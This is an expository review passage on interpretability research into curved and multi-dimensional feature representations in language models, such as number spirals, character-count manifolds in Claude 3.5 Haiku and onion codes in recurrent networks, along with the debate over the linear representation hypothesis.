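For addition, the spiral restored 86 per cent of the effect of the whole vector. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't due merely to having nine adjustable functions. The spiral did worse than the principal components on the last three tasks in the table, which suggests that the models also store something else about numbers. For division by 5, the repeating parts gave no advantage over a polynomial.

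The evidence that numbers lie on a spiral is stronger than the evidence for how the models add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a spiral for the answer, $a+b$, fits the activations at the end of the prompt well in all three models, and they take this as compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm. But the spiral would also fit if a model looked up the answer in a table and then represented it the way it represents other numbers. They traced the steps through individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks only in GPT-J. They also cite other researchers who think language models do arithmetic with a collection of neuron-level rules of thumb.

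### Why a continuous quantity bends

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a more general account of such shapes. In their account, a feature has a set of possible values with distances between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999. They assume that each value has its own direction and that similar values have similar directions. If the value varies continuously, the directions trace an unbroken curve, and if the values form a cycle, the curve closes into a loop. Such a shape is called a manifold. The curve can't be a straight line through the origin, because such a line has only two directions, forwards and backwards.

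Storing a value along a curve in additional dimensions also lets the next layer compute more functions of it with a dot product. If a layer stores a value $z$ between 0 and 1 along a straight line, every dot product with the activation vector changes at a constant rate as $z$ grows. If it stores $(z,z^2)$, the dot product with $(4,-4)$ is $4z-4z^2$, which is 1 in the middle of the range and 0 at both ends. A neuron in the next layer can then respond to middle values without an extra layer.

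Modell and colleagues tested the account on years in GPT-2 small, and on colours and dates in text embeddings from OpenAI. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart along the curve than earlier ones. Distances along the curve matched differences in the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, with a correlation of 0.99. (OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019.) On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909.

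The logarithm is a plausible choice, but the researchers adopted it after the simpler scale failed. They also tested only the geometry of the representations, so the results don't show that GPT-2 uses a logarithmic scale for time when it predicts text.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a curve can be useful in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a language model predicting such text has to estimate how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. The researchers studied how Haiku does this, using prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

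A linear probe after an early layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. However, the average activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe can score well on such a curve if one direction tracks the count, just as height tracks position along a coiled spring, so a high score doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

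Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't. In one prompt, replacing the count within this subspace also changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, 150 well-separated points on a straight line would need some very long vectors, while a curve can keep points apart using vectors of similar length. Second, attention compares the current count $i$ with the line width $k$ using a dot product. If both were stored along straight lines, the score would be proportional to $ik$. A count of 38 in a 40-character line would then get the same score as a count of 19 in an 80-character line, although only the first line is almost full. If both are stored on circles, an attention head can rotate one so that the score depends on $k-i$ and peaks just before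 the line is full. The researchers found heads that do this on the twisting curves, with different offsets. A single head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several together could.

The last step of the calculation needs much less curvature. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

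### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

Ten dictionary entries covered the whole range of character counts. Each was active over one stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two were active at once. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar entries in openly available models, with activity that rises and then falls as the count increases, and finds that automatically written labels often fail to identify their role in counting.

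The training penalty explains why a dictionary would do this. Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has four entries of length 1, spaced 90 degrees apart. A point halfway between two entries needs a value of 0.71 from each, for a total penalty of 1.41. With ten evenly spaced entries, the highest penalty for any point is 1.05, and with a separate entry for every point it would be 1. More entries therefore lower the penalty, although the circle has only two dimensions. Modell and colleagues conjecture that this causes much of the splitting seen in dictionaries.

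The calculation also suggests that splitting should slow down, since going beyond ten entries saves at most 5 per cent of the penalty. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar stretches. Some entries did split further, but according to the width of the line.

The entries and the curve describe the same activations. The entries are easier to find because nobody has to know in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes, including one-dimensional ones, but made little progress until they used the dictionary to find which quantities mattered. But describing the activations with ten entries for the count, more for the line width, and all their interactions is far more complicated than describing them as one curve rotated against another.

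### Position stored as magnitude

Each feature so far has its own fixed subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code in which features do not. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a single hidden vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. Once the network has read the sequence, the hidden vector has to contain all of it.

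The smallest networks appear to give each symbol one direction and mark its place in the sequence by scale. For the sequence "b, d, a", a simplified version of the hidden vector would be

$$h=e_b+0.1\,e_d+0.01\,e_a,$$

where $e_b$, $e_d$ and $e_a$ are the symbols' vectors. The largest term determines the first output, "b". The network receives this output as its next input and subtracts $e_b$, which leaves "d" as the largest term, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

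Researchers compared explanations by editing the hidden vector to replace a symbol and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence. The table gives success rates for networks with hidden vectors of different lengths.

| What the edit assumes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
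| A scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The third method also worked on large networks that do have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The case for the onion depends on the failure of the linear methods in small networks. The search probably didn't cause that failure, because it succeeded on equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs. Probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed on the 64-dimensional networks, even with a hidden layer, but probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

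Crowding is a likely reason for the difference in size. There are 270 combinations of symbol and position, and up to nine are present at once. If their directions were random, the typical interference $\sqrt{k/d}$ would be 0.38 in 64 dimensions but 0.09 in 1,024.

The onion is still a sum, because the equation $f(t)=Az(t)$ holds exactly in the simplified version if we count "d in first place" and "d in second place" as separate features with directions $e_d$ and $0.1\,e_d$. But these directions are parallel, so a probe that outputs 1 for "d" in second place outputs 10 for "d" in first place. Scaling a feature's contribution also turns it into a different feature rather than a stronger or weaker version of the same one.

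Nobody has shown that transformers use such a code. The code also suits only tasks that need the symbols in order, because the network can't reach the third symbol until it has removed the first two. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models may still face similar pressure, since they have to fit a vast number of features into a relatively small residual stream.

### Whether the hypothesis survives

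The interpretability researcher Chris Olah defended a broader version of the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He argued that only linearity really mattered. It requires that different features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only the feature's intensity. A circle can meet both conditions if each point on it lies on a ray from the origin, where the angle gives the day and the distance gives the intensity.

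Engels and colleagues have some evidence that Mistral 7B's circle of days works this way. They moved the activation vector to many points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day. They accept that their features are linear in Olah's sense, and say that "linear" in their title means one-dimensional. The number spirals and the character counts also lie in fixed subspaces of a few dimensions, so they too are evidence against only the one-direction form of the hypothesis, although nobody has tested the scaling condition as directly for them. The onion code is the only case here that is nonlinear in the strict sense, because it breaks the scaling condition.

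Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that a failure of addition or scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board". This seems right for probes, since a property chosen in advance, such as "Thursday", still has a direction. His view is less reassuring for steering, because adding one fixed vector cannot move every day of the week forward by three days.

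Lee and colleagues, by contrast, list the circles, the spirals and the onion together as counterexamples to the strong form. A commenter on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* went further, arguing that things should be presumed nonlinear until someone proves otherwise. The commenter called it "extremely wishful" to hope that whatever is nonlinear is unimportant.

The broader version of the hypothesis also becomes trivially true if a feature may have any number of dimensions, because we can then treat the entire activation vector of any network as one feature. Engels and colleagues avoid this by requiring many sparse features, each irreducible and low-dimensional, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. These requirements can be tested only if they have numerical limits. Six dimensions for a character count may be few in a large residual stream, but nobody has set a maximum.

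Defenders of single directions can also keep their view by treating the seven days as seven features, only one of which is active at a time, and each of the spiral's sines and cosines as a feature with its own direction. The representation is then again an exact sum of features. But the directions for the days are not nearly orthogonal, since neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. This account also predicts less, because seven separate features give no reason to expect "very late on Monday" to lie on the Tuesday side of Monday, where Engels and colleagues found it in Mistral.

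### How common such features are

Engels and colleagues ran the only broad search among these studies and found few clear cases. They scored 1,000 groups of dictionary entries from GPT-2 for how hard they were to split. The circles for days, months and years, which they had already found by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The ranking was somewhat fragile, since another reasonable way of combining the same scores ranked the months 105th.

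The researchers couldn't say why they hadn't found more interpretable features. Such features may be rare, or they may represent things people have no name for. The search also scored only two-dimensional views of each group, so it could easily miss a feature that needs four dimensions, and it depended on the dictionary and the grouping to put the right entries together. The scores measure statistical dependence and don't show whether the model uses a feature as a unit.

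Studies that start from a known quantity avoid some of these problems, but they can't show how common curved features are, because researchers choose quantities, such as dates and counts, that they expect to form a line or a loop. Modell and colleagues note that their method needs a reasonable guess about the distances between a feature's values, and that this guess is hard to make for something like emotions.
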